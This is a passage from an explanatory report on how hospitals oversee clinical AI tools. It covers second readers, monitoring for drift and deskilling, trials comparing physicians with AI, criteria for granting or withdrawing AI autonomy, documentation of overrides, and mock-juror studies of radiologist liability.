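When the doctor and the tool disagree, a second clinician can decide. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes such an arrangement for prostate scans. The software sends uncertain scans for manual review, and if an output looks inconsistent with the scan, the user passes the case to a radiologist and documents why.

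The routine-care figures from the earlier hospital test can be used to estimate what a second reader could add. The doctor and the tool disagreed about 14 of 100 patients and were both wrong about 6. The doctor, deciding alone, was right in about 61% of the disagreements, which gave 88.5 correct decisions per 100 patients. A second reader who settles the disagreements helps only if she is right more than 61% of the time. If she is right in 80% of them, the total rises to 91.2.

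The reviewer should read the case before she sees the first doctor's opinion and the tool's, and ideally she should not know which is which. Otherwise she may defer to the tool, as the first doctor might have. At five minutes a case, reviewing 14 disagreements per 100 patients would take her 70 minutes. That is a reasonable use of time for serious decisions, but probably not for every choice of antibiotic.

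The arrangement can't help the six patients for whom the doctor and the tool make the same mistake, since nobody sends those cases to the second reader. To find such errors, the hospital would also have to send the second reader a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the tool agree. Steering makes this more important, because it leads doctors to agree with the tool when they would otherwise have disagreed.

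### The charge that the clinician in the loop is a weak safeguard

Some critics doubt that better arrangements are enough. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ analysis by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she must document and justify her decision, reassure the patient, and risk blame if the tool was right. They argue that this model of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can reliably catch the errors of complex systems.

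In *Who's really in the loop?* (Lancet, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call human-in-the-loop oversight more symbolic than substantive. Their reasons are that AI can amplify existing inequities on a large scale, that a single reviewer can't detect harms that fall on people with several disadvantages at once, and that clinicians work under constraints that rule out serious questioning of the output. They add that patient loads in many poorer countries make continuous human review unrealistic.

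A doctor can't always tell from her own patients that a tool works worse for one group. Suppose a tool misses a disease in 10% of patients in general, but in 30% of older women who don't speak the local language. If a doctor treats five such women with the disease in a year, the tool would miss 1.5 cases on average instead of 0.5. She couldn't tell this from bad luck, however much time she had for each patient. Only someone who pools results across the hospital could see the pattern.

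The law professor W. Nicholson Price II also thinks policy relies too heavily on individual clinicians, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he distinguishes central review, such as the FDA's, from local review by the hospital and from the work left to the clinician in the room. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) raises a different challenge, which is that AI alone can outperform clinicians who use the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. However, those tasks supply the facts in writing, and much of a clinician's contribution is finding them.

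The reply is that these are failures of organisation. Duke Health, summarising the four conditions, concludes that hospitals must design oversight into the clinical environment rather than rely on individual vigilance. *Beyond Automation* accepts that a process with a human formally in the loop can still be machine-led, but attributes this to a lack of time, authority, training and ways to escalate. AMIA argues for spreading oversight over four loops on similar grounds.

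The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Abulibdeh and colleagues would keep clinicians involved, with AI as one input to clinical deliberation. They also want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and institutions to carry more of the liability. The two sides disagree about whether a hospital can afford review good enough to be a main safeguard, or whether most of the protection must come before the AI's suggestion reaches the doctor.

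The reply also becomes impossible to refute if every failure counts as proof that the hospital organised the review badly. Defenders should say in advance which arrangements would be good enough and what share of wrong suggestions doctors should catch under them.

### What the trials can settle

In the trial of warning cues, physicians with similar training who saw the same faulty recommendations did better when the screen was different. Human limits therefore did not hold their performance at a fixed level, which supports the reply on that point. Everett and colleagues' results and the copilot simulation also suggest that review can work reasonably well when the software supports it.

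But these trials gave physicians time, which the critics say clinics lack. The plan for the warning-cue trial allowed 75 minutes for six cases, or over 12 minutes each, and Everett and colleagues' physicians spent more than 10 minutes on each case. The doctor with 40 suggestions has about one minute for each. Her patients also interrupt her, and she has to find the facts herself. The trials can't show that cues or a different order would help under those conditions, and they didn't examine unequal harm across groups of patients or the pressure of possible blame.

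Evidence from real clinics is mixed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes the use of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. More than half of these recommendations (67) still appeared in the final notes after the clinician's review, though some clinicians may have planned the same step anyway. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the tool. This is reassuring about short-term harm, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians' review prevented any.

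To settle the dispute, researchers would have to vary the review and keep the tool the same. They could randomly assign some wards to use the tool as usual and others to have protected review time, fewer suggestions and a second reader. They could then compare how many of the errors the tool made in normal use reached patients, and how much staff time it took to prevent each one. If the wards with the reorganised review let through almost as many errors as the others, the critics would be right that the clinician is a weak safeguard. If they let through far fewer, the hospital would still have to decide whether it can pay for the extra staff time.

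## Monitoring the arrangement and deciding when to change it

Testing before launch shows a hospital how its doctors and its tool perform at that point. Afterwards the vendor updates the software, the mix of patients changes and the doctors get used to the suggestions, so the hospital has to keep measuring. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, nobody systematically re-evaluates most clinical AI tools in use, and funding for such work is rare.

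Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends once the software goes live, but the finding does not establish this, because papers about a new tool often stop at its launch and a hospital may have monitored the tool without anyone writing about it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes more cautiously that such governance is not absent, but that the literature describes it incompletely and offers little mature evidence from routine care.

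### Why an acceptance rate is uninformative

The easiest thing to count is how often doctors accept the tool's suggestions, because the software logs every click. Suppose doctors accept 950 of 1,000 suggestions, and 100 of the 1,000 are wrong. The acceptance rate is 95% in every row of this table:

| Where the 50 overrides fall | Wrong suggestions stopped | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
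|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong suggestions | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| At random | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| All on right suggestions | 0 | 100 | 50 |

So between 50 and 100 wrong suggestions got through, and the override rate can't narrow that range. Doctors who override 50 suggestions can't have stopped more than 50 errors, but the hospital can use that limit only if it knows how many suggestions were wrong.

Experts can estimate the share of errors that doctors catch by reviewing all 50 overrides and a random sample of 100 of the 950 accepted suggestions. If 24 of the overrides were justified and 8 of the 100 sampled suggestions were wrong, then about 76 of the 950 accepted suggestions were probably wrong, and doctors caught 24 of roughly 100 errors. This estimate is imprecise because 8 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with about 33 to 144 errors among the 950, so doctors may have caught as few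 as 14% or as many as 42%.

A sudden change in the acceptance rate is more useful than its level because the hospital can use it to decide when to take a larger sample of cases. If the rate rises from 85% to 97% within a month, doctors may have stopped reading the suggestions, but the tool may also have improved or the patients may have become easier to treat.

### Review time, outcomes and drift

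Review time has a similar weakness. If checking a suggestion means opening the record, a doctor who accepts it after four seconds hasn't checked it, though she may have reached the same conclusion before it appeared. A long review time is weak evidence of checking, because she may have left the screen open while she answered the telephone. The log is more informative if it also records whether she opened the result the suggestion depended on.

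Patient outcomes can be a misleading guide to whether the doctor or the tool was right in a disagreement. Doctors tend to override the antibiotic tool for the patients who worry them most, and those patients do worse whichever drug they receive. If 10% of them go to intensive care, compared with 3% of the others, the difference isn't evidence that overriding caused harm. It is better to check whether the bacterium in the patient's culture was susceptible to the standard drug, because that doesn't depend on which drug the doctor chose. Many cultures grow nothing, so this check works for only some disagreements.

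A tool can also get worse even if nobody changes it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists several causes, including changes in the patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and how common a disease is. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably during it.

Such drift can be revealed by checking calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If the antibiotic tool estimates a 4% risk of resistant infection for each of 500 patients, about 20 of them should have one. The number would rarely exceed 30 by chance, so if the laboratory finds 35, the tool is probably underestimating the risk.

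The hospital should repeat the check for each group separately. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital, patient group or generation of equipment. For example, a tool might be wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients, including 5 of the 100 on the haematology ward. After an update, it is wrong for 14 of the haematology patients and 36 of the other 900. The total is still 50 errors, but the number on the haematology ward has almost tripled.

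The same article recommends treating each update as a formal change, with version control, validation criteria set beforehand, documented approval and a way to restore the old version. The log has to record which version produced each suggestion, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a rise in errors began with the update.

### Simulated cases with known errors

Sampling real suggestions is slow, so the hospital can also repeat its pre-launch test every few months, with new cases that include known errors. These cases should be simulated because an error planted in a live order could reach a patient.

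The result is less precise than it looks. If a doctor misses a share *p* of errors, her chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. A doctor who catches all 20 could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the number of cases the hospital would need for a stronger claim:

| Errors shown, all caught | Miss rate still compatible with the result |
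|---|---|
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 59 | up to 5% |
| 299 | up to 1% |

If a doctor misses one of the 20 errors, the upper limit on her miss rate rises to about 22%. Pooling doctors' results helps estimate the average. If 20 doctors each catch all 20 errors, the upper limit on their average miss rate is below 1%, but any one of them could still be missing one error in seven.

Adding more cases would not remove the simulation's other limits. Doctors know they are being tested and have no other patients waiting, and the hospital can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. A good result is therefore only weak reassurance. A bad result is still strong evidence of a problem, because a doctor who misses 8 of 20 errors in a quiet room is unlikely to do better on a busy ward, unless she took the test less seriously than her work.

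### How doctors change with repeated use

A tool may affect doctors differently in its first week than it does a year later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how users adapt over time.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that together describe it. Imagine four groups of similar doctors on the same day, with these shares of correct decisions:

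| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 75% |
| Has the tool today for the first time | 83% |
| Has had the tool all along | 79% |
| Had the tool until yesterday but not today | 72% |

- The immediate effect is 83 − 75, or +8 points: what the tool does for a doctor who is new to it.
- The habituation effect is 79 − 83, or −4 points: the change that comes from getting used to it.
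- The global effect is 79 − 75, or +4 points, which is always the sum of the two effects above.
- The skilling effect is 72 − 75, or −3 points: how doctors who have relied on the tool perform without it, compared with doctors who never had it.

A trial that compared only doctors who always had the tool with doctors who never did would show a benefit of 4 points. It would not show that the benefit had halved, or that doctors did worse when the system was down.

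Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a trial in which some doctors always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered, randomly chosen times. They also show that a common alternative, randomly deciding for each patient whether the doctor sees the advice, gives biased results when doctors adapt, because every doctor soon has experience of the tool, even when treating "unassisted" patients. The staggered design requires more doctors to estimate the global effect as precisely, and it assumes that the vendor doesn't update the tool during the trial. Few hospitals could run it alone, but several buying the same tool could run it together by staggering their start dates.

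### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of a negative skilling effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. As Sánchez describes, they looked only at colonoscopies performed without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

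If the AI caused this, patients who had a colonoscopy without it were worse off because their doctors had used it on others. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the two periods may have differed in other ways. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. Patients in the two periods differed in characteristics that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

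A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
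|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their apparent gain afterwards disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The trial therefore found neither lasting learning nor a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their result less certain.

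The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. These doctors had also gained nothing from the AI while using it. If they had not come to rely on it, they would have been unlikely to lose skill without it.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that using AI can weaken people's own skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with 12 problems did better on them than a control group, but solved fewer and skipped more than that group once the help stopped. Part of this gap may be due to dropout, because the control group seems to have lost more participants. The study also used fraction problems and gave help for only one session, and a doctor with ten years of practice may not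 lose her skill so quickly.

Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk, but it has not yet been established in clinicians. Monitoring for it takes little extra work if doctors already record their own view before they see the tool's. If those first answers become less accurate from one year to the next on cases of similar difficulty, the hospital has an early warning. A doctor who knows the tool's answer is coming may put less effort into her own, so an occasional day without the tool would be a fairer test.

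### Whether the clinician's final say improves the result

Monitoring can show that the review is getting weaker. Whether that matters depends on how much the review improves decisions, and some experiments suggest that on certain tasks it makes them worse. A clinician with the final say improves on the tool only if her correct rejections of its suggestions prevent more harm than her mistaken rejections cause. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the tool alone would have scored 87.5%, while the physicians it assisted scored 82.6%. When the physicians departed from the tool's answer, they corrected it in 31 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 67.

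Doctors and researchers began to take this possibility seriously after a trial of GPT-4 in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour for up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and the rest had only conventional resources. Blinded physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning, as in Everett and colleagues' trial. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

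Goh and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on the cases by itself, and its median score was 92%. Its estimated advantage over physicians with conventional resources was 16 percentage points, but this comparison was exploratory, and the interval is 2 to 30 points because there were only three runs of the same six cases. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. The trial showed that access to a strong model does not by itself make doctors perform as well as the model.

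Later trials found that AI help does raise physicians' scores. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise a 2025 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues' trial had a similar result. *AI Consilium* also summarises two meta-analyses from 2026, which found that clinicians with a language model did better than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, although the effects varied widely and many of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

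In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), 81 orthopaedic physicians assessed cases from 307 patients alone and then, a month later, assessed the same cases with a tool called OrthoPilot. Average scores for the three experience groups ranged from 56.2% to 65.4% without the tool and from 72.7% to 76.0% with it. The tool alone also scored higher than the unassisted physicians. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since everyone worked without the tool first.

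#### Recommendations that physicians left out

The most informative recent comparison is a trial by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*. They based 100 cases on real questions that physicians had sent to specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, so a plan could lose marks for including a harmful action or omitting an important one. In the trial, 101 US generalists each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked.

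Physicians scored higher when they had AI available, but still below many AI systems working alone. The transcripts suggest this was because those who consulted GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both their own work and GPT-5.4's answers in those conversations, because each contained useful information that the other lacked.

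So the trial doesn't support removing the physician or leaving the review as it is. A better display might list each recommendation that the physician's plan omits and prompt her to add or dismiss it. That would also suit the model's weaknesses, because more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI systems' advice were omissions.

The scoring may exaggerate the systems' lead. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, which probably lowers the scores of busy physicians who write short notes more than those of models that write everything down.

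#### Evidence from real care

Far less evidence comes from patients. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Lunde searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search could have missed studies that don't name the device, but probably too few to change the overall result.

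Brodeur and Li (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a language model called AMIE with patients who had urgent-care appointments at an academic medical centre. AMIE took each patient's history and presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician. Safety supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The study had no comparison group, and a clinician still saw each patient, so it shows that supervised history-taking is feasible but does not show that the software could make decisions alone. The Kenyan trial of a language model, which found no significant difference in treatment failure, also kept clinicians in charge throughout.

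The comparisons in which AI alone does best therefore come mostly from written cases, which supply the facts a clinician would otherwise have to find.

### The case for letting software act alone

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to a BMJ (2026) analysis. Those who would drop this review for some tasks base their argument on the comparisons above. If a tool is right more often than the doctor who checks it, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, her changes make care worse on average. Checking also takes time that other patients need.

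They also ask what would happen to the patient without the software. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system they evaluated. For a patient who waits three months for a specialist, the alternative to the software may be closer to doing nothing than to a careful review. Wu and colleagues add that clinicians can't keep checking every output as the volume grows, and they expect health systems to move towards auditing.

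Prescription renewals are a natural place to begin because a clinician has already chosen the drug, the patient has taken it for some time, and a delay can mean missed doses. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews some long-term prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. Under the announced plan, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software acted alone in that class. The software would then move from human-confirmed execution to bounded delegated action on the autonomy gradient.

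A staged start like this is much better than switching the software on for everyone. Reviewing 250 cases would reveal a tool that fails often, but it could easily miss a rare and dangerous failure. If the physicians found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 120 in 10,000 renewals.

Another model could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that teams of AI models could reduce potentially harmful errors, especially when the models came from different companies and a strong one did the final review. Some other combinations did not help. This check costs little per case, but it can't add facts missing from the record.

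### The case against

Results on test questions may not carry over to real patients. Wu and colleagues added clarifying details to some of their cases so that there was enough information to answer, whereas a doctor has to get such details by questioning the patient. Even in these favourable conditions, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried a risk of severe harm if someone followed the system's advice directly. The strict grader may have inflated these figures, but even a tenth of the lowest would be about 3 in 1,000 cases. Every model's performance also fell when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

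Clinicians also have information that the tool lacks. The man with the abdominal infection told his doctor about the hospital abroad, and no model could have found that in his record. The same problem can arise when a prescription is renewed. A woman who takes lisinopril for her blood pressure may have become pregnant since her last visit, and the drug can harm the fetus. Software can ask her, but it has to ask the right question, and she has to understand why it matters.

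This argument supports a narrower review than the usual one. Suppose the software is right for 970 of 1,000 patients. For 30 of the 1,000, the doctor knows a relevant fact that isn't in the record, and the software is wrong for 20 of those 30. If she overrides it only for these 30, she corrects 20 errors and introduces at most 10. If she also overrides it for another 60 patients on a general feeling, and is right about only 10 of them, she corrects 10 more errors but introduces up to 50. The hospital should therefore want her to intervene only when she can name a relevant fact that the software lacks. This rule would prevent some correct overrides, because experienced doctors sometimes notice that a patient is ill before they can say why.

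Finally, someone must be accountable for the result. A patient who receives the wrong drug needs a person who can explain what happened and put it right, and a monthly audit doesn't provide that. A hospital or company can take on this duty without a doctor signing each prescription, but only if it agrees to do so before any patient is harmed and the patient knows whom to call.

### More authority, less or none

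A hospital that finds its doctors catching few errors might conclude that it should give the tool less authority, because nobody is checking it, or more, because the check adds nothing. Which is right depends on how safe the tool is by itself on that task:

| | Tool alone is safe enough | Tool alone is not safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch most of its errors | Keep the review, or test whether it is still worth the time | Keep the tool as advice |
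| Doctors catch few of its errors | Consider letting it act alone | Repair the review or withdraw the tool |

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one, and a hospital that counts only acceptances can't tell whether it is there.

To give a tool more authority, a committee should require all of the following for the particular task:

- The hospital can describe in advance which patients the task covers, and the software reliably passes everyone else to a clinician.
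- Tests on the hospital's own patients put the rate of serious errors below an agreed ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error.
- In those tests, clinicians' changes to the tool's output did more harm than good, or too little good to justify the time.
- Somebody can notice an error and reverse it before it does lasting harm.
- A named person watches the results, and staff can still do the work when the software is off.

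The second requirement will exclude many tools, because few hospitals treat 3,000 similar patients in a short time. Hospitals could pool their cases, but a tool that is safe in most of them may still be unsafe in one. Under the fourth requirement, a prescription renewal is a better candidate than a clot-dissolving drug, because a pharmacist can cancel the renewal, while the drug takes effect in minutes.

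Liu and Liu propose two documents for recording such a decision. An "automation scope of practice" sets out what the software may do and under which conditions, much as a hospital defines what a junior doctor may do unsupervised. An "autonomy safety case" links that permission to evidence from the site where the software is used and lists the remaining risks. They also propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions for permitting it are no longer met.

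The committee should set the triggers for a downgrade before launch, because afterwards people will find reasons to wait. The antibiotic tool might return from pre-filled orders to a ranked list if doctors catch fewer than 80% of the errors in a simulation, if resistant infections on any ward clearly exceed the tool's predictions, or if the vendor installs an update that nobody has tested locally. A downgrade gives doctors more of the work, so it helps only if they have time to do it.

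A tool should have no authority while it is misreading data, while a serious injury it may have caused remains unexplained, while nobody is monitoring it, or while the vendor won't tell the hospital which version is running. In these cases the hospital should switch the tool off first and investigate afterwards.

Switching the tool off can also harm patients. In the earlier example of routine care, doctors made 88.5% of decisions correctly with the tool and 84% without it, so a suspension would lead to 45 more wrong decisions for every 1,000 patients treated. The number would be higher if doctors had lost skill while using the tool. The committee should therefore decide in advance who investigates, how quickly, and what result would let the hospital switch the tool back on.

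## Recording and defending a decision made with AI

A hospital judges a tool on thousands of cases, but a doctor usually has to answer to patients, colleagues and courts for her decision in a single case. In the antibiotic example, the doctor kept a man with an abdominal infection on cefepime, although the tool estimated only a 4% risk and recommended a standard drug. She may later have to explain what the tool recommended, what reasons it displayed, what else she knew, and why she didn't follow the recommendation.

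The people who ask will need different things from her:

- The patient wants to know why he received this drug and whether software influenced the choice.
- The colleague who takes over at night needs to know which new result would justify a change.
- A regulator looking into a faulty tool needs the software version and the data it used, to find other patients with the same problem.
- A court asks whether she met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done with the information available at the time.

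A doctor who sees 40 suggestions in a shift won't remember a particular one a year later, so she needs a record. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests that surgeons may increasingly have to document the AI's role in a decision and justify departing from its advice.

### The doctor's reasons and the tool's

One way to tell a doctor's own reason from a report of the tool's output is to delete the tool from the explanation and see whether any reason is left. "The tool estimated a 4% risk" leaves no reason, but "I asked about earlier resistant infections and he has had none" is unchanged because it is the doctor's own.

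Sometimes a clinician has no reason for a decision apart from the AI tool's recommendation. That can be acceptable if she relied on the tool's validation results and had no relevant information that the tool lacked. If she records both points, a colleague can check them.

A doctor who copies the tool's reasons into her notes as if they were her own can mislead later readers. If the tool lists "no antibiotics in the past 90 days" as its main reason and she writes the same words without asking the patient, a later reader will think she confirmed the history, when her note and the tool's reason both come from the same record. If the listed reason isn't what produced the tool's suggestion, her note repeats that error too.

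Doctors, like language models, can justify a decision afterwards with reasons that played no part in it. This is harder when the doctor writes a note before anyone knows the outcome, especially if the software has also saved what she thought before she saw the AI's suggestion.

### What the record should contain

The software can save most of the record without any typing:

- the tool's name and version, and the time of the suggestion
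- the patient data it used, with their dates, and anything missing
- the suggestion and the screen as the doctor saw it, including warnings
- any further information she opened
- her first view, if she recorded one, and her final order.

The hospital should save a copy of the screen the clinician saw, because running the tool again may produce a different output due to an update, a late laboratory result or a language model's variability.

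The doctor then adds what the software can't know, which is any relevant fact from outside the record and her reason for the decision. For the man with the abdominal infection, her entry could be:

> **Override, 14:20.** Antibiotic tool 3.2 suggested a standard-spectrum drug (estimated risk 4%). The patient reports a resistant infection treated in hospital abroad last winter, which is not in our record or among the tool's inputs. We are continuing cefepime and have sent a culture. We will narrow at 48 hours if it shows no resistant organism.

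For another patient, whose doctor followed the suggestion:

> **Acceptance, 16:05.** Antibiotic tool 3.2 suggested ceftriaxone and metronidazole instead of cefepime (estimated risk 3%). I asked about recent antibiotics, resistant infections and hospital stays abroad, and there were none. Her blood pressure is stable, and the results the tool used are from today. I changed the order and will reconsider if she gets worse or the culture shows resistance.

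In each entry, the doctor records something she found out for herself and what would change the plan. Her entry for the accepted suggestion is as specific as her entry for the override, because she may also have to explain why she followed a suggestion that was wrong.

Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about cases where their assessment differs from the tool's. For example, software may flag a patient as a suicide risk, and the psychiatrist may disagree after talking to him. It would be better for her to record what he said about his plans, who is with him tonight and when she will see him again than to write only "low risk on clinical assessment."

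### The cost in time and the risk of stock phrases

The earlier time budget gave a doctor 45 minutes to review 40 suggestions. If she spends 45 seconds writing a note on each, the notes take up 30 of the 45 minutes meant for review, leaving her about 22 seconds to check each suggestion.

If she has to give a reason only for changes of mind and serious overrides, she might write ten notes in a shift, which would take seven and a half minutes. For the other 30 suggestions, the hospital would have the automatic log but no reason, which seems acceptable when the possible harm is small.

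Doctors who don't have time to write all their notes will use stock phrases, such as "AI output reviewed, clinical judgment applied". That phrase could go into any patient's chart, so it doesn't show why the doctor made a particular decision. It may even damage the doctor's defence if the log shows that she accepted the AI's suggestion after four seconds. Software that drafts the doctor's reasons has the same fault, since it can describe a check that nobody made.

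A hospital can test entries for stock phrases by removing the names from 20 of them and asking a colleague to match each one to its case. If the colleague can't, the entries are too generic to justify the time spent writing them.

Some doctors may prefer to leave no record of an override, but the tool's advice may still be on file. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. If the radiologist has written nothing, a court will see what the software found but not why she disagreed.

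### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might react to such a disagreement. They recruited 1,334 adults in the United States, of whom 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed a lung cancer. In both stories the patient or family sued. Participants answered one question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

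The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
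| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the finding the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than with no AI. When the AI had missed the finding too, participants were no less likely to side with the patient than with no AI, unless they were also told how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong.

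One explanation for the penalty is that the flag removes a common defence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out to them. A radiologist can normally reply that the abnormality is obvious only in hindsight, but here the AI marked it at the time, without information about the patient's outcome.

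Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI gets everything right, so they have more sympathy for the radiologist when they learn that AI makes mistakes. The results for the brain bleed fit this explanation well. For the lung cancer, the error rates lowered the figures by only 5.6 and 7.1 points, and with roughly 136 people per version, differences of that size could be due to chance.

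The 50% error rate is also a debatable excuse for the radiologist. If half of the flags are wrong, she had good reason to doubt this one, but an even chance of a brain bleed is a strong reason to look again. What she did after seeing the flag should matter more than the error rate.

### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up experiment by the same group suggests that it does matter to jurors. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both versions, she concluded that there was no bleed. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug,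 which made the bleeding worse.

Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. The 53% is close to the 56.3% in the version of the earlier experiment without AI, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI flag.

In the double reading, the radiologist read the scan an extra time and also formed her own view before she saw the AI's result. Participants may have respected that independence more than the extra reading. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing a radiologist who reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag.

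The result also supports keeping a good record, although the experiment didn't test this. Participants could give the radiologist credit for the first reading only because the story mentioned it. In a real case, her lawyer would need a timestamped record of that reading. Bernstein and a co-author, the law professor Brian Sheppard, likewise stressed careful documentation in an interview with AJMC (2026).

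Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that double reading takes longer, and he leaves each practice to weigh the extra time against the legal risk. The experiment measured only blame, so a hospital that adopts double reading for patients' benefit still needs evidence that it catches more bleeds.

### Accepting or rejecting advice about treatment

Bernstein's cases involve missed findings. With treatment advice, a doctor can also defend a decision by pointing to standard care, and legal scholars had expected this to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

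*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that expectation on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. In the study's scenario, a doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and an AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the decision harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

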